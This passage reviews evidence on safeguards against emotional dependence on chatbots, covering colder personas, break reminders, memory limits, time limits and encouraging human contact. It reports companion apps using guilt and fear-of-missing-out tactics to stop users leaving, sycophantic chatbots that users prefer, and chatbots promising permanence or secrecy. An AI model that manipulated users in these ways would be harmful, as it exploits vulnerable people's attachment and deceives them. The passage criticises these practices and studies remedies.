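Safeguards against reliance must cover general-purpose chatbots to reach most of the people concerned. A third of the adults in Kirk's main trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through products such as ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues argue that policies aimed at companion apps miss people who start confiding while doing something else.

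The best-tested safeguard is to make the chatbot less like a friend. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found distant versions just as helpful as friendly ones and became less attached to them. But they were slightly less comfortable disclosing to the distant versions, which matters if they have no one else to tell. Also, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the others. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues supports making chatbots less flattering, but companies have a reason to resist, since 54.6% of people who tried three styles of chatbot most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

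Companies could also stop chatbots from pressing users to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six companion apps answered goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. These tactics increased engagement. One of Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees had to tell a chatbot to "shut up". Removing such prompts should shorten conversations, but it might not reduce dependence. A ban on them would need an exception for safety, because asking a suicidal user whether they will be all right tonight also prolongs the chat.

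A company that can withdraw a model should not let its chatbot promise always to be there, and one whose staff may read conversations should not let it promise secrecy. Honesty is reason enough to avoid both promises. The case of the man who lost his companion shows how much a withdrawal can hurt, but one case can't show that plainer language would have kept him from becoming attached.

Break reminders every three hours would reach some of Vecchione's participants, whose sessions lasted up to four hours, but would miss people who return often for short chats. Even the heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial averaged only 28 minutes a day. There is little evidence that limits on memory, which California and New York have adopted for minors, reduce attachment. Kirk's team randomly varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and found that this made little difference to attachment,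 at least among adults over four weeks.

Encouraging human contact is the only one of these safeguards aimed directly at the fourth step, but general encouragement may not be enough. In the ChatGPT trial, the text version mentioned the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages and suggested social activities in about 15%, more than the voice versions. Text users still ended up more dependent than voice users. Text and voice differ in many other ways, so the advice may have helped a little without offsetting those differences.

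Zhao and Epley's experiments lend some support to Varadarajan and colleagues' suggestion that a chatbot could help the user ask someone safe for a short talk. A ten-minute call is more like the favours tested in the experiments than help with managing a mental illness is. If the sister of the woman with panic attacks reacts well, the woman learns from experience that her sister can respond well, which a chatbot's reassurance could not teach her.

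A strict time limit carries the greatest risk because it applies regardless of what other support the user has. It would affect heavy users most, and people with suicidal thoughts already report relying on chatbots more than others do. A child in California who reaches the one-hour limit halfway through describing abuse could lose the only listener they have. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as use increases, but someone who fears judgment might take this as rejection. In Fang and colleagues' own trial, heavy use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than heavy use of text.

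Vecchione and colleagues propose gentler measures but have not tested them. Users could set their own stopping points, and the chatbot could slow down conversations that become long or repetitive and offer a route to human help when someone uses it heavily for serious distress. A company could also add a rule that no limit takes effect while a user is disclosing danger. If a user has no one else to tell, it could hold off on any limit until they have another source of support.
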